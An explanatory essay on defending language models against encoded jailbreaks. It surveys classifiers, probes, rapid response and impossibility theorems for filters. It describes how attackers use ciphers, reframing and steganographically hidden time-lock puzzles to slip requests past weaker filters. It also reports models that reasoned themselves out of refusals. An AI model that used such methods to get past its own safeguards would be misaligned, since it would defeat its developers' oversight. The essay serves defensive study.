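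Image spam became much less common over the next few years. Better filters probably contributed, but the extra bandwidth and unattractive, speckled images would also have given spammers reasons to drop it.

### Judging the sender

A mail server can also reject a message because of where it came from. Each computer on the internet has a numeric address, and filtering services keep lists of addresses that have sent a lot of spam. Checking this sender reputation doesn't involve reading the message, so misspellings and pictures don't help a spammer evade it. A spammer can still get around the list by using a new computer or address, but these are harder to get than a new spelling.

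Spammers met that cost by using botnets, which are networks of other people's infected computers. Earlier research had found that about a fifth of the sources sent about four fifths of the spam, which made it practical to block the busiest ones. Virus Bulletin's *An update on spamming botnets* (2009) examined two million spam messages from 2006 to 2009 and found that the infected computers were spreading widely across internet addresses. Blocking a few busy groups of addresses would therefore catch a smaller share of the spam.

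No single method ended spam. It still made up roughly 70% of email in 2006, according to the Taipei Times (2006), but users with several layers of filtering received very little of it.

### How far the comparison goes

A filter with a list of known ciphers has the same weakness as a virus scanner with a list of decoders. The equivalent of generic decryption would be a model that decodes the prompt and judges the plain text. Nachenberg's problem with chips also applies, because a small filter model can't decode a cipher that only a larger model can read. The problem is more serious for language models because a cipher that is too hard for the filter works on the newest and most capable models, while a virus written for the 80286 could infect only older computers.

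A language model's filter would have more work to do than a virus scanner even if it could decode every request perfectly. Once a polymorphic virus has unpacked itself, the scanner can search for an exact sequence of bytes. A harmful request can be worded in any number of ways, so the filter has to judge its meaning. Requests written in verse or the past tense are more like metamorphic viruses, because they contain no encrypted original to recover.

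Song and colleagues prefer to model what is normal, which works better against ciphers than against changes of framing, because reframed prompts read like ordinary text. A rule that treats unusual text as suspicious would also flag many prompts in low-resource languages. Sending those prompts to a slower, more careful check would be fairer than blocking them, if the check can read the language.

A virus has to unpack itself on the victim's computer, where the scanner can observe it, but a model can read an encoded request and write an encoded answer, which the user decodes on another computer after it has passed every filter. The harmful text may never appear in plain form anywhere the developer can check. An output classifier therefore has to detect harmful content while it is still encoded.

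AI agents bring back some of the scanner's advantage. An agent that runs a program or sends an order to a supplier must do so in a form the other system accepts, even if the agent's own instructions arrived in a cipher. A monitor can check the command or order at that point. This wouldn't help when the only harmful product is written instructions.

Spam filters also benefit from the spammer's need for volume. *Tightening the net* (Carpinter and Hunt, 2006) describes a spammer who emails 200 million addresses to sell a $50 product. If 0.001% of recipients buy it, the spammer makes 2,000 sales and earns $25,000 at a 25% commission. A filter that stopped 99% of the messages would reduce this to $250, which might not cover the spammer's costs. Someone who wants dangerous instructions from a model may need only one good answer, so a filter that stops 99% of attempts can still fail if they keep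 trying.

The developer of a hosted model can at least see those attempts, because anyone testing a jailbreak on it has to send each version to the company that runs it. A virus writer could buy an antivirus program and test new versions against it in private. The company can suspend the attacker's account, much like blocking an address with a bad reputation. But the attacker can open new accounts, as spammers moved to new computers, or test prompts on an open model first and send only the most promising ones to the hosted model.

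## Attempts to close the whole class

Virus scanners learned to recognize old viruses in new disguises by letting them unpack themselves. A developer who wants something similar for language models needs a defence that stops transformations it has never encountered. To test for this, researchers can divide the variants of an attack into two sets, build the defence on one, and measure it on the other. The relative reduction

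1 − ASR after the defence / ASR before it

should then be large on the held-out variants as well as the familiar ones, without much increase in over-refusal.

A held-out variant can test a defence only if it works as a jailbreak before the defence is added. Over-refusal also needs to be measured on harmless requests in the transformed form, because tests on ordinary chats would be unlikely to reveal a filter that blocked all Morse code. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's fix for past-tense jailbreaks worked on new topics too, but they didn't test it on another tense, so their results don't show whether it works on a held-out variant.

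### One example of each attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumes that attackers will keep finding new jailbreaks and examines how much a company can block after seeing one successful example of each. Its benchmark has six attack strategies, each with a held-out variant.

| Strategy | Variant the defence sees | Held-out variant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cipher | Caesar shift or ASCII codes | Morse code |
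| Gradual conversation | Plain text | Leetspeak or Base64 |
| Repeated rewording by a second model | Reworded request | Adds translated words, stray characters and misspellings |
| Request inside another task | A table or program to complete | A paragraph to complete |
| Request for a warning instead of a refusal | The request alone | Adds an agreeable opening |
| Many examples of compliance | Some examples | More examples |

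The researchers protected GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with Llama Guard 2, an open input classifier. For each strategy, another model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of the observed attack, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the guard on the imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. This cut the attacks' average success rate by 99.6% on the familiar variants and 93.6% on the held-out ones.

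That is a strong result from one example per strategy, though the held-out attacks kept 6.4% of their original success, about sixteen times the 0.4% that the familiar ones kept. The guard needed the imitations to perform this well. When it was trained only on repeated copies of the observed attacks, the average attack success rate across both kinds of variant was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when it was trained on the full set of imitations.

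The paper charts the results for each strategy but doesn't give the numbers, and the overall average could hide a strategy that still partly works. For example, if all six had started out equally successful, one could have kept 38% of its success while the other five fell to zero.

Morse is also only a moderately hard test for a guard trained on Caesar shifts and ASCII codes. All three are standard codes, and none resembles the conversations used as harmless examples. A guard could do well by learning to flag strange text without decoding it. The imitations may have encouraged this, because the model that wrote them sometimes changed a request's meaning while encoding it. An invented cipher made of ordinary English words would be harder to catch this way.

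The over-refusal figures don't show whether the guard blocks harmless messages in Morse, because a guard that blocked every message in Morse would have scored equally well. Peng and colleagues found only a small increase in over-refusal, but they measured it on WildChat, which also supplied the guard's harmless training examples. They set the guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been before.

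The strongest alternative on familiar attacks used regular expressions, which match particular patterns of characters. With only one example per strategy, these cut the success rate more than fifteenfold, but they did much worse on held-out variants, a weakness they shared with virus signatures. This was probably because each expression only had to match one attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one for each jailbreak or imitation, with instructions to make it generalize, but it passed the check if it matched that prompt and no harmless ones. An expression written for ASCII codes might look for long runs of numbers, for example, and so miss Morse code, which contains none.

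Rapid response also depends on the company noticing that a jailbreak has worked. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response may not be enough when a single answer could cause serious harm, because the company fixes the problem only after the model has given that answer.

### Teaching a model to reason about the rules

In refusal training, a model usually has to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's deliberative alignment also teaches it the text of the rules. The company starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without safety data. It gives the model requests with the relevant part of the safety policy and collects answers in which the reasoning refers to that policy. It then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on these prompts and answers, so that the model has to recall the rules. Finally, during reinforcement learning, another model that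 can see the policy scores the answers.

If this works as intended, the model should treat a request in ROT13 as it would the same request in plain English, which includes answering harmless questions. Generic decryption similarly lets a virus scanner detect encrypted viruses.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless prompts. It also reports strong generalization to situations outside the training data. The best test of this for input transformations would be to leave encoded and non-English jailbreaks out of the training and then try both on the finished model. OpenAI's announcement has no figures for that test. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi writes that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were mostly designed against models without this training, so attacks aimed at o1's reasoning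 might succeed more often.

Results on OpenAI's reasoning models suggest that the training generalizes only partly. The o1 models often interpreted past-tense requests correctly but misapplied the rule to them, and o4-mini screened simple ciphers inconsistently. The refusals are also hard to interpret, because outsiders don't know which ciphers OpenAI included in training.

Learning to reason doesn't by itself make a model safer. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models whose own reasoning led them to stop refusing harmful requests after they were trained on harmless reasoning problems. Its remedy was to retrain a small Qwen model on 1,000 science and mathematics problems with added examples of reasoning about safety policies. A small number of these examples was enough to restore the model's refusals. Policy training may therefore need few examples, though restoring ordinary refusals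 is easier than extending them to an unfamiliar cipher.

### Classifiers trained on many disguises

Anthropic put most of its effort into separate classifiers. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues had fine-tuned models on successful attacks, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to code. This matches the later finding that GPT-5.1 resisted most encodings but often answered requests disguised as code or equations.

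Constitutional Classifiers train on requests and answers that a model without safety training writes to cover lists of permitted and restricted content. Software and other models then disguise these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, applying known jailbreaks, or combining several methods. Another model invents further attacks. The input classifier also learns to block attempts to set up a private code for the conversation, because the output classifier might fail to decode an answer written in it.

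If only the restricted examples were in Base64, the classifier could learn to block all Base64. Disguising the permitted examples the same way forces it to learn something about the content.

For the main held-out test, the researchers collected 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods and transformations not used to disguise prompts in the classifiers' training data. They kept only prompts that got a harmful answer from an unrestricted model, so failures can't be explained by a model being unable to understand or answer the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attempts by itself and 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary conversations and 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

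This is better evidence of generalization than the Morse test, because it covers far more kinds of attack. But the attempts were new mainly to the input classifier. The output classifier sees only answers, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that these may have resembled its training data. The unfamiliar jailbreaks also tended to damage the model's answers, which probably made those answers look more suspicious. Finally, the researchers chose the blocking thresholds using their collection of jailbreaks, which appears to include the held-out attempts.

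In one comparison, larger input classifiers had a smaller performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar transformations. This gives some support to the idea that classifiers learn more than a list of known transformations. A developer who runs a small classifier to save money may therefore lose some protection, particularly against new attacks.

### People looking for a way through

Sharma and colleagues also tested an early version of the classifiers against people, who can adapt to the defence in a way that a fixed set of held-out attacks can't. They invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions with at least half the detail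 of an unrestricted model. Nine showed it answering more than six at that level.

That early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, so nobody could have deployed it. The result shows that classifiers could resist sustained attack if over-refusal didn't matter. The later version had a low refusal rate, but these attackers never targeted it directly.

The participants tried encodings and many other methods, but the two main tactics in the best reports were rewording the question so that it sounded harmless and getting very long answers. Long answers gained points from the automatic grader but were not necessarily useful. The success of rewording fits what researchers found with verse, where much of the success came from replacing incriminating words. A successful rewording is also harder to count as a failure of the filter, because a question reworded far enough may no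 longer be the forbidden one.

### Judging the question and answer together

More testing exposed a weakness that did involve disguises. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scattered a request through a longer text for the model to reassemble, and others that had the model answer in code words or riddles. These attacks had a large jailbreak tax. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%.

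The solution was a single classifier that reads the whole exchange, and later versions of the system did this with less compute. The table shows how each version performed against paid testers. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Relative cost | Ordinary requests refused |
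| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last system's result of only one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts could be partly luck, since the first system's rate would have produced only three or four. The three newer systems together had eight, compared with about nineteen expected at the first system's rate, which is stronger evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. The comparison is imperfect because the systems protected different Claude models, and the questions and payments also changed.

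Most of the improvement in over-refusal probably came from changes in training or calibration rather than from the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused just 0.073%. Their claim of a fortyfold reduction in compute compares the last system with the compute-heavy one in the second row. Compared with the older design, the last system uses about 29 times less compute.

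### Probes inside the model

The last system costs about an eighth as much as the one before it, mainly because it starts with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works on the activations the main model has already computed. At each token *t*, the probe calculates

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

where aₜ is the list of activations, and w and b are fixed during training. A higher z means that the exchange looks more harmful. The probe averages z over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd word doesn't set it off. If the score gets high enough in use, the system calls in a separate classifier and combines the two verdicts. This happened with about 5.5% of ordinary traffic.

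Such a probe is hard to train because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange can begin innocently. Penalizing the probe equally at every token would train it to flag innocent openings. The researchers instead weighted each token's penalty in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score. Tokens with low scores then count for very little, while a confident false alarm is penalized heavily.

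On an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe of this kind would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Probes could be especially useful against ciphers. A small classifier may be unable to read a code that the main model understands, but a probe works on the main model's own activations. If the model has to decode a request to answer it, those activations should contain some trace of the decoded meaning. Probes might therefore generalize better, but the published results don't show this because they combine all kinds of jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, and that combining them worked better than using either alone. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific questions.

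The probe's test set was about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was not in the training data. Holding out testers is more realistic than holding out transformations, since attackers choose their own methods, but it can't show how many of the testers' methods were new to the system.

None of these attempts has closed the class completely. Experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system in the third row, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, some complicated ciphers also got past a deployed Anthropic classifier more than half the time, but they made the answers considerably worse.

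### How much work a jailbreak takes

If determined experts keep breaking systems' safeguards, the time they need may be a better measure than whether they succeed. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading systems, often with the companies that built them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

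That is roughly a fortyfold increase, and a novice would probably need much longer. But the figure comes from two chosen systems, and seven hours is still only one working day for an expert. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In July 2026, FAR.AI failed to jailbreak two newer models, which suggests that the best-protected systems have since become harder to jailbreak.

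The gains were also uneven, and some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the difference mainly to how much effort each company puts into defences. It finds almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. In data from a public competition, ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance.

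### Local repairs or a general defence?

Much of the evidence fits the view that each fix works only against the attacks it was designed for. Regular expressions lost much of their effect on new variants, fine-tuning didn't carry over reliably from text to code, and models that handle Base64 well have failed on invented ciphers. If so, developers can only keep adding fixes, and Rapid Response speeds that up.

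The classifiers are the best evidence against it. They blocked thousands of attempts that used unfamiliar transformations, and their low refusal rate on ordinary traffic shows that they don't simply block nearly everything. But they may be blocking text for its unfamiliar form, which that refusal rate wouldn't reveal because ordinary traffic contains few ciphers. A defence that responds to meaning and one that rejects anything strange would get similar scores in most of these tests. The difference would matter little to most users for an invented cipher, but a great deal for a language such as Zulu. Publishing refusal rates for harmless requests in the held-out transformations would do much to settle which kind of defence the classifiers are.

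The claim that defences raise the cost of an attack is easier to support, because it allows for attacks that still succeed. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a task of many steps. They assume that an attacker gets a detailed answer at 60% of the steps and a half-detailed one at the rest, with a 95% or 50% chance of completing the step. The average chance per step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

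compared with 0.95 for someone using an unrestricted model. Over 50 steps, the average chance of finishing is about 36,000 times lower, and their own simulation puts the median reduction at about 100,000. They stress that this is only an illustration. Real steps aren't independent, and people can recover from a bad answer by asking again. The calculation also has no bearing on harms that take only one answer.

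Safeguards that only delay misuse can still be useful. The institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between learning that a dangerous capability is coming and malicious users being able to access it easily. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare. But the buffer shrinks as equally capable models become cheaper to build, and companies can't patch the open models that people have already downloaded.

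The strongest of these defences also cover few subjects. Anthropic built its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where few harmless requests closely resemble dangerous ones. The institute found it much easier to jailbreak models on other subjects. Anthropic's published rules for its chemical-weapons classifier list phishing scams and counterfeit money among the topics to let through, presumably because the classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons. The classifier could therefore work as designed and still let through a request for a phishing email in an unfamiliar cipher, which only the model's own refusal training or another filter could then stop.

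## Can a filter in principle catch every encoding?

Anthropic's classifiers stopped most disguised requests but let some ciphers through. More training might fix that, or it might be impossible for any filter to catch every encoding. Two groups of researchers have tried to prove that it is impossible.

### One text, two messages

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, considered a filter that sees only the model's finished answer. It passes on an answer with a permitted meaning and replaces any other with something harmless, such as a refusal. Their argument that this can't work has four premises:

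1. The model can follow instructions to apply a one-to-one mapping g to its answer, so that it writes g(x) instead of x.
2. The user knows the inverse mapping, g⁻¹, and can recover x.
3. If x is forbidden, then g(x) is also forbidden for any user who knows g⁻¹.
4. The filter doesn't know which inverse mappings the user knows.

The third premise, which they call the *invariance of semantic censorship*, is hard to dispute because a bread recipe in Base64 is still a bread recipe to anyone who can decode it.

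Suppose a crossword site's chatbot may say "cheer" but must not reveal the solution "jolly". It writes "afccp". A user who moves each letter two places forward reads "cheer", and one who moves each letter nine places forward reads "jolly". A filter can't distinguish these users from the text alone, so if it must never let "jolly" through, it has to block "afccp".

Blocking only gibberish isn't enough either, because the ordinary English word "cheer" is "jolly" with every letter moved back seven places. A user who has agreed on that shift with the chatbot can decode "cheer" to get the solution, so the filter has to block "cheer" too.

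Few pairs of words are related by a letter shift, but the theorem allows any one-to-one mapping between texts. Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts up to n tokens long, and let P be the permitted ones. The theorem is that

P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

so a filter that respects invariance must block everything or nothing. To see why, suppose that text a is permitted and text b is forbidden. Let g swap a and b and leave every other text alone. If the model's answer is b, it writes a, and a user who knows about the swap recovers b. By invariance, a is then forbidden, which contradicts the starting assumption.

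The proof is valid, but an attacker can use this swap only if they already know the forbidden answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would need a mapping that works without that knowledge, such as encryption. Encrypted text normally looks encrypted, so the conclusion that even ordinary English is suspect matters less in practice than the theorem implies.

The theorem also doesn't cover a filter that sees the prompt in which the user has to explain the mapping. Glukhov and colleagues suggest getting past such a filter with a standard key exchange, in which the user and the model each choose a secret number and send each other a value calculated from it. Both can then calculate the same key, but an observer who reads every message can't feasibly work it out. However, the model has to keep its number somewhere, and a developer who can read its hidden reasoning or its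 calls to a code tool could find it.

### Programs inside prompts

A prompt can contain a program that decodes a hidden request, and an input filter has to determine what the program will produce. Glukhov and colleagues connect this problem to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. The theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program might print a bread recipe only if some enormous search ever succeeds, so the filter would have to determine whether the search will succeed.

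Rice's theorem applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues point out, it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. It also rules out only a filter that is right every time. A cautious filter could still run the program for a few seconds and block the prompt if the program hasn't finished, though it would sometimes block a harmless program.

### When the filter is weaker than the model

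*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about prompt filters that have much less computing power than the model. Most filters are weaker than the models they protect. The version published in 2026, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, gives the example of Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models.

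The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The solution to the puzzle is

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two primes, p and q. A solver starts with r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The creator, who knows p and q, can take a shortcut by first replacing 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

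For example, take p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 1,000, so that n = 55. Without the shortcut, the solver has to square 1,000 times. The creator works out that 2^1000 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 40, then that 2^16 leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 55, so the solution is 31. Anyone can factor 55, but a real puzzle uses a number too large to factor.

The attack then goes as follows:

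1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key.
2. The attacker turns the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string of bits that looks random.
3. A language model writes an innocent prompt, using these bits in place of the random numbers that normally help choose its words. If "bake" and "make" were equally likely, for instance, a 0 could select "bake" and a 1 "make".
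4. The target model recovers the bits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

The prompt hides the request in a puzzle but reads like an innocent prompt, so a filter that looks for strange text won't flag it. The filter would have to solve the puzzle to find the request, which it doesn't have time to do. Unlike in Glukhov and colleagues' argument, the user and the model don't need to share a secret.

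### What Ball and colleagues assume and prove

The result assumes that time-lock puzzles are as slow to solve as cryptographers believe, which nobody has proved. It also assumes that innocent prompts are varied enough to carry the hidden bits and that the filter lets nearly all of these prompts through, since otherwise the filter could block everything.

The theorem may require a very large gap in computing power between the filter and the model. If the model can run for t steps, the theorem covers filters that run for far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and t were a million, the filter would have to run for well under 1,000 steps. A filter with a tenth of the model's computing time could fall outside the theorem.

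Ball and colleagues also use a specially built target model. They start with any model and modify it to behave normally on almost all innocent prompts but check every prompt for a hidden puzzle. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a talk by Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress that the theorem doesn't show that a model already in use can be jailbroken.

Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that an outside body may have to filter a model it can't inspect, and would need a filter that works on any model. That argument is good when applied to a regulator who distrusts the developer, but a developer who trained the model only needs a filter that works on that model.

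If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or has a public key that the attacker can use, Ball and colleagues rule out much stronger filters, including ones more powerful than the model. Both results require a model built to help attackers.

Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that check answers, which holds even when the filter is stronger than the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that the proof constructs a new measure of harm along with the new model. Under that measure, an innocent-looking answer is harmful if it hides a puzzle with a harmful solution. The puzzle in the proof would take impractically long for anyone to solve, but Ball and colleagues note that an easier one would still defeat weaker filters. An attacker could leave a computer working on the easier puzzle overnight, long after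 the filter had to decide. The theorem gives no reason to think that filters will miss harmful instructions written in plain English.

Researchers have since used much simpler encodings to exploit the gap between filter and model on several commercial systems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025).

### Blocking whatever the filter can't read

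A filter that can't decode a user's cipher can still stop the message by blocking all text it can't decode. This would stop most of the ciphers that attackers have used, since text in those ciphers is visibly encoded. It would also block honest users whose text is unusual, including people who write in a language the filter handles poorly.

Marinov and Fitzgerald describe an earlier defence for image classifiers and similar systems that can answer "I don't know". The defence looks for two rules that fit all the training examples but disagree about the new input, and abstains if it finds them. Under certain conditions, such a system rarely abstains on unmanipulated inputs and rarely gets manipulated ones wrong. It wouldn't help against Ball and colleagues' hidden puzzles, because a weak filter can't tell those prompts from innocent ones and would abstain about equally often on both.

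A stricter developer could allow only answers from an approved list, but Glukhov and colleagues point out that this would make the model far less useful. Even a list with two answers, such as "yes" and "no", could let a user extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per letter, "jolly" would take 40 questions. The attack would work only if the input filter let all 40 through, and a developer who looked at them together might see the pattern.

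### Looking inside the model

Both arguments assume no access to the model's internals, but a developer can inspect them with probes, which might detect the meaning of an encoded request once the model has decoded it. Glukhov and colleagues left internal activity out of their analysis and doubted that monitoring it could provide guarantees. Ball and colleagues say that a defence needs access to the model's internals.

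*Neurofilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) tested linear probes on a case from Glukhov and colleagues' argument, in which the model encodes its answer. In the test, an AI agent holds a patient's records and talks to an insurance agent, who may ask about the patient's policy and latest hospital visit but not about unrelated medical details. The researchers trained the probes to recognize requests for forbidden details, then told the AI agent to move each letter of its reply three places back in the alphabet. The probes remained highly accurate, though slightly less confident, in all but the model's earliest layers.

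The test covered only one model (Qwen2.5 32B), one privacy task and one simple cipher. The request was in plain language, and the probe checked it before the model began to reply. The result shows that encoding the answer doesn't help an attacker if the defender can catch the request, but not that a probe can recognize a request written in cipher.

The accuracy may also be inflated. The benchmark combines about 40 malicious prompts and 40 harmless ones with 200 patient profiles. Das and Fioretto kept the exact combinations used in training out of the test set, but most of the test prompts probably appeared in training with other patient profiles.

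Their other results suggest that probes are not universal detectors. On the insurance task, a probe trained to recognize harmful requests in general never exceeded 65% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes also became less accurate when applied to a fine-tuned version of the model they were trained on.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that a model can have a secret set of triggers that no efficient probe can predict, because predicting them would break a standard cryptographic tool. This argument again concerns specially constructed models. Experiments are needed to show whether probes can detect an honestly trained model's understanding of a cipher.

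### Using a stronger filter

Ball and colleagues' theorem about prompts doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model. They set that case aside because anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and because someone would still have to make sure the filter itself was safe. Neither reason shows that a strong filter would fail. A developer might reasonably run a second copy of a model just to check the first, if the extra cost were acceptable.

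However, a filter as capable as the model it guards can still miss encoded text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed most of Huang and colleagues' invented ciphers when it guarded another copy of itself. The filter also has to use its computing power to decode the text and then judge the result correctly.

Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. This conclusion goes beyond their theorem about prompts. The theorem covers only filters far weaker than the model, and it doesn't show how strong a filter must be to work well on a real model.

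### Mistakes in decoding

Real models also make mistakes when they apply complicated mappings. Glukhov and colleagues accept this but note that a model with a code tool can do the calculation exactly. A defender could also monitor the tool and read the decoded text there. Without a tool, a cipher can still be too hard for the model or degrade its answer, but this protection is weakening as models improve.

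### Imperfect, useless or cheap to bypass?

The theorems show that no filter is perfect, and only under their assumptions. They don't show that filters are useless or that attackers will bypass every patch with little effort, though people often treat the three claims as one. If the user and model can share any mapping, a filter that sees only answers can't catch every harmful one without blocking everything. A prompt filter much weaker than the model it guards can't protect every possible model. Quanta Magazine's conclusion that there will always be a way through any wall is too broad, because neither theorem covers every defence or shows that a particular deployed model is vulnerable.

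A filter can miss some encodings and still be useful. Constitutional Classifiers made Claude 3.5 Sonnet block many more of the unfamiliar jailbreak attempts, a result consistent with both theorems. Glukhov and colleagues call filtering by meaning "fundamentally misguided" but accept that it can make attacks harder. They recommend adding ordinary security measures, such as limiting what untrusted users and inputs can make a system do.

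The claim about easy bypasses needs evidence about how much work they take. In Ball and colleagues' proof, the attacker does very little work, but only because the target model has been built to find and solve hidden puzzles. Against an ordinary model, an attacker has to find an encoding that the model can read, that the filter misses, and that refusal training doesn't cover. The UK AI Security Institute's expert needed far longer to jailbreak one system than another, and nobody could have predicted that difference from either theorem.
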